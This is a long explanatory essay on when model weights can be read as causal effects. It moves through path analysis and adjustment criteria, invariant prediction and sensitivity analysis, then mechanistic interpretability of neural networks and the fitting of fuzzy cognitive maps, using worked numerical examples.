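Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, identifies Haavelmo's *a* with the causal coefficient and recounts a 1992 dispute about it. The economist Arthur Goldberger held that *aX* is the expected value of *Y* if *X* were fixed. The statistician Nanny Wermuth replied that *a* could not mean that, since *aX* differs from E[*Y* | *X*]. Pearl thinks both were right, because a structural coefficient has a clear meaning in terms of an intervention but none in terms of the distribution of the data.

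On this reading, a modeller who writes Y = aX + ε assumes that the effect of X is linear and the same for every individual, and that once X is set, intervening on any other variable in the model makes no difference to Y. Pearl notes that experiments could refute the assumptions that the effect is linear and that other variables make no difference, but not the assumption that the effect is the same for everyone, since nobody can observe one patient at two doses at once. Any causal conclusion is then conditional on these assumptions.

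### Choosing which inputs to include

Given a graph, two rules determine which regression gives which effect. Both concern paths, which are chains of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. *Adjusting* for a variable means including it as an input. A path is *blocked* if we adjust for a variable on it that is not a collider there. It is also blocked if it has a collider and we adjust for neither the collider nor anything the collider influences.

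- The *back-door criterion* is for the total effect of X on Y. Adjust for variables that X does not influence and that together block every path starting with an arrow into X.
- The *single-door criterion* is for the direct effect in a linear system. Adjust for variables that Y does not influence and that together block every path between X and Y except the arrow from X to Y.

In a linear system, if the adjusted variables meet a criterion, the regression coefficient of X equals the corresponding effect.

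To see the rules at work, add a fourth variable to the dose example. Z is illness, X the dose, Y recovery, and R a rating that the patient gives the clinic, which goes up with both the dose and the recovery:

X = Z + U
Y = X − 3Z + E
R = 3X + Y + F

Z, U, E and F are independent with variance 1. Three paths connect X and Y: X → Y, X ← Z → Y, and X → R ← Y. Only X ← Z → Y starts with an arrow into X, and adjusting for Z blocks it because Z is not a collider on that path. R is a collider, so the path through R stays blocked as long as we do not adjust for R. Adjusting for Z alone therefore meets both the back-door and single-door criteria, so the coefficient of +1 is both the total and the direct effect of the dose.

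The two criteria require different adjustments for the effects of illness (Z), as in the Table 2 fallacy. No arrow runs into Z, so estimating its total effect of −2 requires no adjustment. Estimating its direct effect of −3 requires adjusting for X, which blocks both Z → X → Y and Z → X → R ← Y.

Here is what happens to the weight on the dose as an analyst adds inputs:

| Inputs | Weight on dose | Average squared error |
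| --- | --- | --- |
| X | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| X, Z | +1 | 1 |
| X, Z, R | −1 | 0.5 |

Adding illness as an input removes the bias, but then adding the rating creates a new bias that reverses the sign of the dose's weight, which had been correct. Among equally ill patients who gave the same rating, those on a higher dose must on average have recovered less, or they would have rated the clinic higher. Prediction error falls with each added input, so an analyst who picks inputs by predictive accuracy ends up with the wrong sign. Records that cover only patients who gave high ratings can cause a similar bias even if the rating is not an input.

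### Randomising an input

In a randomised experiment, the researcher assigns X at random. This replaces the equation for X, as Haavelmo's government replaced the equation for income, and deletes every arrow into X. No back-door path remains through recorded or unrecorded variables, so the coefficient from regressing Y on X alone is the total effect. If doctors assigned doses at random, the slope in the dose example would be +1 even if no one measured illness. If the effect differs between people, the coefficient is an average of their effects.

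Randomising X does nothing for the other weights in the model. It doesn't even guarantee the weight on X if the model includes something that X affects. Take the earlier blood-pressure drug, with its direct effect of −2 and, because of weight gain, its total effect of +1. Suppose that an unrecorded trait V, such as inactivity, raises both body weight M and pressure Y:

M = 3X + V + N
Y = −2X + M + 2V + E

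X is randomised, and V and N have variance 1. Regressing Y on X alone gives +1, as it should. An analyst who wants the direct effect adds M and gets

Ŷ = −5X + 2M

The drug's direct effect is −2, not −5, and each kilo raises pressure by 1, not 2. Body weight (M) is a collider on the path X → M ← V → Y, so adjusting for it opens the path. The two wrong coefficients still give the right total effect, −5 + 2 × 3 = +1, so checking the total would not reveal the errors in the direct and indirect effects. To estimate those effects correctly, the researcher would have to measure V or find a way to randomise body weight too.

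### Stability across environments as a test

Researchers can rarely randomise every input, but conditions often differ between hospitals, years or countries anyway. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use such differences to turn autonomy into a statistical test. They assume that for some set of inputs, with coefficients γ, the equation

Y = μ + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + … + ε

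holds in every environment, and that the noise ε has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of those inputs. In a linear system without feedback, the direct causes of Y satisfy this if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, and if no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

For every subset of the inputs, the method fits a regression in each environment and tests whether the coefficients and the size of the residuals agree across environments. It discards the subsets that fail and identifies as causes only the inputs that belong to every remaining subset. If each test wrongly discards a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the method identifies a false cause at most 5% of the time, because whenever the true set of causes remains, any input common to all the remaining subsets must be a true cause.

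Suppose the dose records come from three hospitals. The first is as above. In the second, doses vary more for reasons unrelated to illness (U has variance 5). The third is like the first, but with noisier ratings (F has variance 3). The weights on the dose are:

| Inputs | First hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| X, Z | +1 | +1 | +1 |
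| X, Z, R | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With data from the first two hospitals only, the model that includes the rating passes the test, although its weight on the dose has the wrong sign. Given enough records, the correct model is the only other one that passes, so the method still identifies dose and illness as the causes. However, its confidence set for a coefficient combines the values from all the models that pass, so the set for the dose would include both −1 and +1, and the sign of the drug's effect would remain unknown until data arrived from the third hospital. An unstable weight is good evidence that a model has the wrong inputs, but a model with the wrong inputs may also have stable weights if the environments haven't yet differed in the right way.

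Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, clearly varied more in the experimental data than in the observational data. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of another gene, YPL273W. YPL273W is therefore a candidate cause of YMR321C's activity, unless some set of genes without it also passes the test.

The method can miss real causes. With a single environment it identifies no causes, because the model with no inputs passes trivially. Effects can also cancel. Suppose Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, with equal noise in A and B. One experiment sets A to its usual average of 0, and another does the same to B. Y has the same distribution in both experiments as it does without intervention, so the model with no inputs passes again, even though A and B are both direct causes.

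Violated assumptions are more serious, because if an environment acts on Y directly, or a hidden variable influences both Y and its causes, the true set can fail the test and the guarantee no longer holds. Peters and colleagues describe a version that allows some hidden confounding, but ordinary regression can't find its coefficients, and the computation is much harder. Even the basic version has to search all subsets of the inputs. The number of subsets doubles with each added input and exceeds a billion at 30 inputs, so they suggest screening the inputs first. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) adds that analysts can seldom validate the output of such methods on the data at hand, which leaves them unsure whether to trust it.

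### From linear models to neural networks

Much of this carries over to neural networks, but as claims about the whole function rather than about single weights. The back-door criterion depends only on the arrows, so it holds whatever the shape of the relationships. If adjusting for Z meets it, then

E[Y | do(X = x)] = the average of E[Y | X = x, Z] over the whole population's values of Z

Training on squared error moves a network's predictions towards E[Y | X, Z], so averaging them in this way estimates what would happen if the dose were set to x. The data must cover the relevant combinations of X and Z. If no very ill patient received a low dose, the network's prediction for such patients at that dose is a guess. The argument from randomisation applies to networks unchanged. The principle behind invariant prediction also applies, with an arbitrary function replacing the weighted sum, though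 the main results of Peters and colleagues are for linear models.

The single-door criterion does not carry over, because it picks out one coefficient and a non-linear system may have no single number to pick out. Suppose a drug's effect on recovery is exactly

Y = max(0, X) − 2 × max(0, X − 1)

A network with two hidden units can exactly represent a drug whose effect reverses, where recovery rises by 1 per unit of dose up to a dose of 1 and falls by 1 per unit after that. Both weights from the dose to the hidden units are +1. The network is then a correct causal model of the drug, but someone who read either +1 as "the drug helps" would be wrong about every dose above 1. With several inputs, the effect of one can also depend on the values of the others.

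### When nobody can check the assumptions

Pearl mostly concedes that these assumptions are hard to check, and Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis* warns that a good fit does not validate the diagram. Pearl argues that no other method could reach the same conclusions from weaker assumptions, so it is better to state the assumptions openly. That is a good reason to state them, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

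*Sensitivity analysis* is a more practical reply. It calculates how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. In a linear model that leaves out a confounder V,

weight on X = causal coefficient + (effect of V on Y) × (difference in V per unit of X, other inputs equal)

In the dose example, the regression on dose and illness gives +1. For the drug to be useless in reality, the product on the right would have to equal 1. We can express this in terms of explained variation. Let p be the share of the variance in dose, after accounting for illness, that V explains, and q the share of the variance in recovery, after accounting for dose and illness, that V explains. With the variances in this example, the size of the bias is

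√(q × p / (1 − p))

If p and q are equal, they must both reach about 0.62 before the bias reaches 1. Illness, for comparison, explains half of the variance in dose and 82% of the variance in recovery that remains after accounting for dose. A hidden trait with the same two shares could produce a bias of about 0.9, which would cut the drug's effect from +1 to about +0.1 without reversing it. A doctor may well have an opinion on whether such a trait could have gone unnoticed, but no one can form such an opinion about the bare assumption of "no unmeasured confounding". The calculation covers only an omitted confounder, not a wrongly drawn arrow, such as one that treats the clinic rating as a cause of recovery.

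The best-known use of this reasoning concerns smoking, where Freedman himself found the causal case compelling. Some statisticians had suggested that an inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that if such a trait alone made the lung cancer rate nine times higher in smokers than in non-smokers, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could identify one that was.

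## The view that weights are causes inside the fitted model

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, treat a network as a system in its own right, with the weights as causes inside it. They start from the fact that a trained network has no hidden causes. Its owner has every weight on file and can run the network again with a single one changed. By contrast, nobody can list every cause of a patient's recovery, which is why statisticians need sensitivity analysis.

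### The network as a causal system

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use a test of causation from the philosopher James Woodward. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. Apply this test to the weighted sum in one unit of a network,

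h = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b

where a₁ and a₂ are the activities of two earlier units. If someone sets a₁ one higher and leaves a₂ alone, h rises by exactly w₁. So whenever w₁ is not zero, a₁ is a direct cause of h. The reverse does not hold, since overwriting h leaves a₁ where it was.

The equation for h is therefore a structural equation, and the assumptions that Freedman found missing in social science hold by construction. The programmers chose the arrows, and the equation omits no input. Autonomy holds too, because overwriting one unit does not change the formula for any other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that observations of a network are exact and experiments on it are perfectly repeatable. Researchers can also intervene on the weights themselves. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for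 Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, compare a weight to a switch. They zero or shrink the weights leaving a unit, hold all other weights fixed, and record how much the network's outputs change over many images.

Confounding also occurs inside networks, but it does little harm there because the weights can be read from the model file instead of estimated by regression. Suppose units A and B both copy the input X, and a third unit computes C = A − 2B. Regressing C on A alone gives a coefficient of −1, because B always moves with A. But the weight from A to C is +1, and directly increasing A by 1 while leaving B unchanged raises C by 1.

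A weight can be a cause inside the fitted model and still misstate its input's effect in the world. In the one-input dose model, Ŷ = −0.5X, a higher dose lowers the prediction although it raises real recovery, so the model would predict badly once doctors stopped choosing doses by illness. If they gave everyone the dose x, recovery would average x while the model predicted −0.5x, and the average squared error would be 10 + 2.25x². At a dose of 2, the error would be 19, compared with 5.5 on the records used for fitting.

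### Direct and total effects between units

Most effects in a network pass through several units, so the distinction between direct and total effects matters here too. Suppose an input X has a weight of +1 to the output and +2 to a second unit M, and M has a weight of −1 to the output. For the moment, let M simply pass on its weighted sum:

M = 2X
output = X − M

The direct effect of X on the output is +1, and the total effect is 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. If an experimenter raises X by 1, the output rises by 1 if she holds M fixed and falls by 1 if she lets it change. Both interventions are correct. The experiments of Ahmad and colleagues on early layers measure total effects, because the later units can change in response.

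Connections that skip over units are standard in the *transformer*, the type of network used in today's language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, the *residual stream*, which all later layers read. A layer can thus affect the output both directly and through any combination of later layers. If there are 20 units in a row between input and output, and each connects to all the later ones, there are more than a million routes from input to output.

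Nonlinear units bring a further complication, because the effect of an input then depends on the values of the others. Give M a second input V with a weight of +1, and let M output zero whenever its weighted sum is negative:

M = max(0, 2X + V)

Raising X from 1 to 2 now has three different results, depending on V:

| V | Output at X = 1 | Output at X = 2 | Effect of raising X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
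| 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −10 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

The weights are the same in every row. When X rises by 1, the weight of +2 always adds 2 to M's input, but M's output does not always rise. A single weight therefore supports an exact causal claim about one step of the computation. A claim such as "X lowers the output" covers many steps and is true only over some range of inputs.

Transformers also depend on context through a mechanism called *attention*. They process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and attention determines how much information each position in the text receives from earlier positions. The network computes these proportions again for every text, so no fixed weight connects one position to another.

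### What "mechanistic" means

Most defenders of the mechanistic view deny that a list of all the weights would be a complete causal explanation, even if every non-zero weight is a cause. According to Millière and Buckner, a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the system's behaviour. Writing a language model out as one enormous formula would only describe it again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a paradox that researchers know each part of the network exactly and still do not understand the whole.

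In practice, people use "mechanistic" loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of the word. The narrowest requires causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the network's intermediate steps. A broader use covers any research on a model's internals, causal or not, and the other two refer to a particular community of researchers and to the whole field of interpretability. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his group's work from the attribution maps then common in computer vision. In its first article, published in 2020, the group aimed to understand neurons "in terms of their weights".

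Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition under which an explanation must concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation by experiment. They call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if it also matches the intermediate steps. For the linear network above, "the output is −X" is behaviourally faithful, but it leaves out M and so gives the wrong output when someone freezes M.

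The mechanistic view holds that weights are causes inside the network, which is close to true by definition, and a sceptic like Freedman could accept it. It also holds that people can sort millions of weights into mechanisms they understand, which is a conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* and argue that the field cannot succeed unless it is true. The evidence for it comes from attempts to sort weights in this way.

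### Curve detectors

Olah and his colleagues announced the programme in *Zoom In* (2020), which reported that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. They studied *circuits*, small parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour, and proposed testing someone's understanding of a circuit by whether they can predict what editing its weights will change. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), from the same series, likens the weights to a compiled computer program, whose instructions are all there but mean little until someone works out what the variables stand for.

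Their most thorough case was a group of ten curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Each of these neurons responds to curves at a particular orientation. The researchers established what the detectors and the neurons feeding them respond to, and then examined the weights connecting them. Neurons for short lines and rough curves had positive weights to a curve detector at positions where those lines and curves lay along the detector's own curve. The ten detectors were rotated copies of one design, so a fairly short explanation covered about 50,000 weights.

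In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested the explanation by building a replacement circuit. They set its weights by hand, following the design rather than copying the trained numbers, and showed it curves of many sizes and orientations. The hand-made neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did, though they worked less well on colours and textures. Similar responses alone would show only behavioural faithfulness, but because the researchers had taken the design from the trained weights, the experiment is also good evidence that they had read those weights correctly.

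Curve detectors are unusually easy to name. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this *superposition*. If a neuron responds to both French text and legal citations, a weight of +0.7 from it to neuron B can't be read as "French raises B", although the weight is as much a cause as any other.

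### Circuit tracing

One response is to replace the neurons with *features*, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the original model's neuron layers from features. The largest version had 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 10 million for the small model. When the 10-million-feature version replaced the small model's neurons, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

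For a given prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, and then draw a graph of the active features. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

edge = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

To make the weight of each edge in a prompt's graph well defined, researchers freeze the attention proportions at their values on that prompt, along with another nonlinear step that rescales the residual stream. The remaining direct influences are linear, so the weights of the edges entering a feature add up to its total input. Each weight therefore measures a direct effect in one text, with the attention proportions and rescaling held fixed. In the graph for a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, basketball features have positive edges to the answer "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

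Freezing attention also removes it from the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part.

The graphs describe the substitute network, so Ameisen and colleagues checked them by intervening on the original. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the answer. Reversing the activity of the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the new last digit matched that of 9 + 9. This match may be partly luck, since reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured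 effect of deleting the earlier feature. The substitute and the original responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but their responses diverged considerably in later layers.

### Interference weights

The researchers can calculate a fixed number that holds for every input, which they call a *virtual weight*. The tempting reading of a weight requires such a number, and a graph for one prompt doesn't give it. Each feature writes to the residual stream along one direction and reads from it along another. The virtual weight from feature s to feature t is the overlap between the direction s writes along and the direction t reads along.

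But millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. If three features share a plane and their directions are spaced as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees, the overlap between any two directions is cos 120° = −0.5. A feature that writes along one of them then has a weight of −0.5 to any feature that reads along either of the other two, whether or not that connection is useful. Ameisen and colleagues call this *interference*. They found large virtual weights between features that are never active together, and such weights have no effect on any text the model normally processes.

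Their remedy adjusts each weight for how often the two features are active together. If aₛ and aₜ are the activities of source and target, the adjusted weight is

virtual weight × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

The fraction is the source's average activity, with each moment counted in proportion to the target's activity. A virtual weight of 3 between two features that are never active at the same time becomes 0, and a virtual weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if this average is 4. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest raw weights were connections to unrelated concepts, and the list made much more sense after the adjustment.

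Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment has drawbacks. It ranks some tiny virtual weights at the top of the list only because their features are often active together. It handles inhibition even worse. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. If a source feature always switches its target off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the source is the reason the target is inactive.

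The adjustment also has a conceptual drawback, because the adjusted weight is partly a causal coefficient and partly a summary of data. The virtual weight depends only on the network, but E[aₛaₜ] is an observed association that would change if the researchers ran the same network on different texts.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference more directly. Their transformer has one layer and 2.9 million weights, and can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct route from "IN" to the output promotes the token "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight is a cause by Woodward's test, but it isn't part of a mechanism for doing anything. Training left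 it in place because other influences usually outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues therefore gave each weight two scores. Its *effectiveness* is how much it alters the model's output probabilities, and its *helpfulness* is how much the prediction error would rise without it. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a large weight is not necessarily important. For example, one feature becomes active at line breaks in computer code, and its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. Position also affected the feature through attention, but those contributions almost exactly cancelled the direct ones, leaving little more than a constant. The direct weights alone would have wrongly suggested that position controls the feature.

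Discarding the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the model's error of roughly 3.3 by only about 0.01. But writing out all the virtual weights had turned 2.9 million numbers into 331 million, and about half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Researchers would therefore still have tens of millions to interpret, in a model with a single layer. Turner and colleagues suspect that the features are the wrong parts and that a better choice would leave fewer connections. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether researchers need learned features. They found that a language model's ordinary neurons describe its computations just as sparsely as one common type of learned feature, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly.

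### Networks trained to have few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI in which nearly all weights are zero. A connection whose weight is zero cannot interfere. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

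They then gave the models 20 simple Python code-completion tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform it with every other node frozen at its average activity. The resulting circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models with similar prediction error.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening mark, so it detects that a string has begun. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts. In this circuit a signed weight can be read almost as naively as anyone could wish, once the reader knows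 what positive and negative stand for. (The sizes are less informative, since rescaling a unit can change its weights and leave the output the same.)

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a good fit, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a failure they had not yet seen.

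However, the search for small circuits can give misleading results. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main finding on two of three language tasks, then tested a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". Some nodes also changed roles, including one that was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the reduced one. The weights in such a circuit are real causes in the reduced network, but assuming they work the same way in the full network repeats the mistake of applying the dose model's −0.5 to patients. Drori blames the search procedure, which can also find competing circuits for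 the same task, and leaves open whether sparse training is promising.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) test weights one at a time. They delete a weight, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passes only if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule also works on new text. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Such a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does, and most weights had no rule that passed, even in the sparse models.

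Later work has moved from code to simple stories. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracts circuits from a model trained on such stories, covering a first worked example and 15 other prompts. For 14 of the 15, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's behaviour, with a median of 12. It is uncertain whether any of this extends to large models. Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. These results are preliminary, and according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), researchers still struggle to keep sparse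 models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

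## Whether weights defined as causal keep that meaning once fitted: fuzzy cognitive maps

A fuzzy cognitive map is a network of named concepts. Its inventor defined each signed weight as a causal influence, which an expert would supply, whereas in an ordinary neural network nobody specifies in advance what a weight means outside the network. Researchers later began fitting the maps' weights to data, and often still called them causal.

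### Kosko's definition

The engineer Bart Kosko introduced fuzzy cognitive maps in 1986. According to IEEE's *Fuzzy cognitive maps*, he was extending the cognitive map, an older kind of diagram whose arrows show a person's beliefs about what causes what. Osoba and Kosko (2019) recount in *Beyond DAGs* that the first published fuzzy cognitive map took its arrows from a 1982 newspaper editorial on the Middle East by Henry Kissinger. Its concepts included Islamic fundamentalism and the strength of the Lebanese government.

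The weight from concept j to concept i, written w_ji, lies between −1 and 1 and stands for the degree to which j causes i. The maps are called "fuzzy" because they represent causation in degrees. A positive weight means that i increases when j increases, a negative weight means that i decreases when j increases, and zero means no causal link.

Degrees of causation in a fuzzy cognitive map combine differently from the causal coefficients of a linear system. *Advancing Explainable AI with Causal Analysis in Large-Scale Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Tyrovolas, Kallimanis and Stylios, 2024) uses Kosko's original algebra, in which an indirect effect is as strong as the weakest arrow on its route, and the total effect is as strong as the strongest route. Suppose A affects C directly with weight 0.3, and also through B with weights 0.8 and 0.5. Kosko's total effect is 0.5, while Wright's rules for linear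 systems give 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7.

To run a map, a computer repeats one update rule:

a_i(t+1) = f(Σ_j w_ji a_j(t))

Here a_j(t) is the activity of concept j at step t, usually between 0 and 1, and f is an increasing function that keeps the result in range. Osoba and Kosko illustrate the rule with a map of dolphins and sharks, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1:

| From | Clustering | Fatigue | Rest | Threat | Fleeing |
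| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clustering | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Fatigue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rest | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Threat | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fleeing | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In this map, f is 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. If only the threat is active at first, the sums for clustering and fleeing are +1, so the dolphins bunch together and flee. At the next step, fatigue receives 1 + 1 = 2 and the threat receives −2, so the dolphins are tired and the shark is gone. The dolphins then rest, which attracts a shark, and the four-step cycle starts again.

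Osoba and Kosko model a shark that won't go away by *clamping* the threat, which means holding it at 1 regardless of the rule's output. This is the intervention do(threat = 1). The map then enters a three-step cycle in which the dolphins tire, cluster and flee but never rest.

An expert's map therefore directly predicts the effects of interventions, but its predictions are only as good as the arrows the expert drew. In an example from Panda and Kosko's *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures*, an expert forgets to include sharks, so the map predicts that the dolphins will keep resting.

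### How researchers fit the weights

Experts find it hard to state the sizes of weights, and Osoba and Kosko note that the same expert may give different sizes on different days. The number of weights also grows with the square of the number of concepts (*The Learning of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps With Noisy Data*, 2019). Researchers therefore turned to learning the weights from data.

*Hebbian* rules strengthen the weight between two concepts that are active together. Osoba and Kosko warn that the plain version creates spurious links between any concepts that happen to occur at the same time. They prefer a *differential* version, which compares changes. Whenever concept j changes, it applies

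new w_ji = w_ji + μ × (Δa_j Δa_i − w_ji)

where Δ means the change since the previous step and μ is a small step size. The weight drifts towards the average product of the two changes. Osoba and Kosko call such joint variation a proxy for causation, and it is a weaker proxy than a regression coefficient, because the rule makes no allowance for any third concept.

In the dolphin map, the rule gives one weight the wrong sign. Clustering and fleeing always switch on and off together in the map's four-step cycle. Each product is +1, so the rule drives the weight from fleeing to clustering towards +1, although that weight is −1 in the map that produced the cycle. Comparing fleeing with the change in clustering one step later would give about −0.5, which has the right sign. But the same comparison also gives −0.5 from clustering to fleeing, where the map has no arrow.

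Wozniak, Mkhitaryan and Giabbanelli (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data*, used evolutionary search to build a separate map for each of 722 people in a Dutch programme that encouraged eating fruit. They started from 100 random weight matrices and ran each as a map. For up to 100,000 rounds, they then swapped parts between matrices, changed a few weights at random, and favoured the matrices whose output came closest to the data. Each map had 16 concepts and up to 256 weights but had to match only 32 numbers from two follow-up surveys, so many different sets of weights can fit equally well.

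Other researchers fit the weights with gradient descent, as in neural networks, or with the pseudoinverse, a matrix formula that gives least-squares weights in a single calculation. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the pseudoinverse and says its learned weights correspond to the coefficients of a set of regression models, one for each concept.

### Inverting f turns the fit into a regression

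This correspondence is exact when f is the sigmoid function, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a common choice. The update rule can then be solved for the weighted sum:

ln[a_i(t+1) / (1 − a_i(t+1))] = Σ_j w_ji a_j(t)

The left side is the log odds of the concept's next value. In *Linear Regression Approach to Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with History Data*, Niskanen learns the weights from this equation by converting each concept's next values to log odds and regressing them on the current values of all the concepts, with no constant term. The learned w_ji is therefore the difference in the log odds of concept i's next value between moments when concept j differs by one unit and the other concepts in the map are the same.

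Take the drug once more, with every variable now on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that recovery really follows

recovery(t+1) = f(0.5 × dose(t) − 1 × illness(t))

and that there are three records:

| Dose | Illness | Next recovery | Log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.33 | −0.7 |

Regressing the log odds on dose and illness returns the true weights, +0.5 and −1. If the map has no concept for illness, the weight on dose is

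[0.4 × 0 + 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × (−0.7)] / (0.4² + 0.8² + 0.6²) = −0.58 / 1.16 = −0.5

An expert who knew the drug would have drawn a positive arrow, but the fitted map has a negative one, so anyone who applies Kosko's definition to it will conclude that the drug does harm.

Evolutionary search and gradient descent usually skip the inversion and reduce the error in the concept's value directly. This is still regression, but non-linear, and leaving out illness distorts the weights in the same way. With noisy data the two approaches can give different weights, because log odds magnify errors near the ends of the scale. An error of 0.01 changes the log odds by 0.04 around 0.5, but by 0.70 between 0.98 and 0.99.

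Niskanen tested the method on data produced by running an expert map of Parkinson's disease for nine steps. The map has eight concepts, including tremor, slowness of movement and the stage of the disease. The regressions recovered the experts' weights almost exactly. A genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, was given the same data and found quite different weights. Of the experts' 44 non-zero weights, 15 have the opposite sign in the algorithm's solution. For example, the weight from slowness of movement to the stage of the disease is +0.7 in the experts' map and −0.5 in the algorithm's. Yet at the values where the experts' map settles, both sets of weights give 0.96 for the stage of the disease.

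Niskanen argues that regression makes the weights unique and gives their interpretation an objective basis. But the regressions recovered causal weights here because the map that produced the data contained every cause and no noise, which a researcher with hospital records can't assume. The uniqueness is also fragile, because most concepts in the map settle within a few steps. To the two decimals that Niskanen prints, the nine rows of inputs include only six distinct ones, too few to determine eight weights. Niskanen acknowledges that the inputs overlap so much that the significance tests are unreliable.

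### Causal feedback or association

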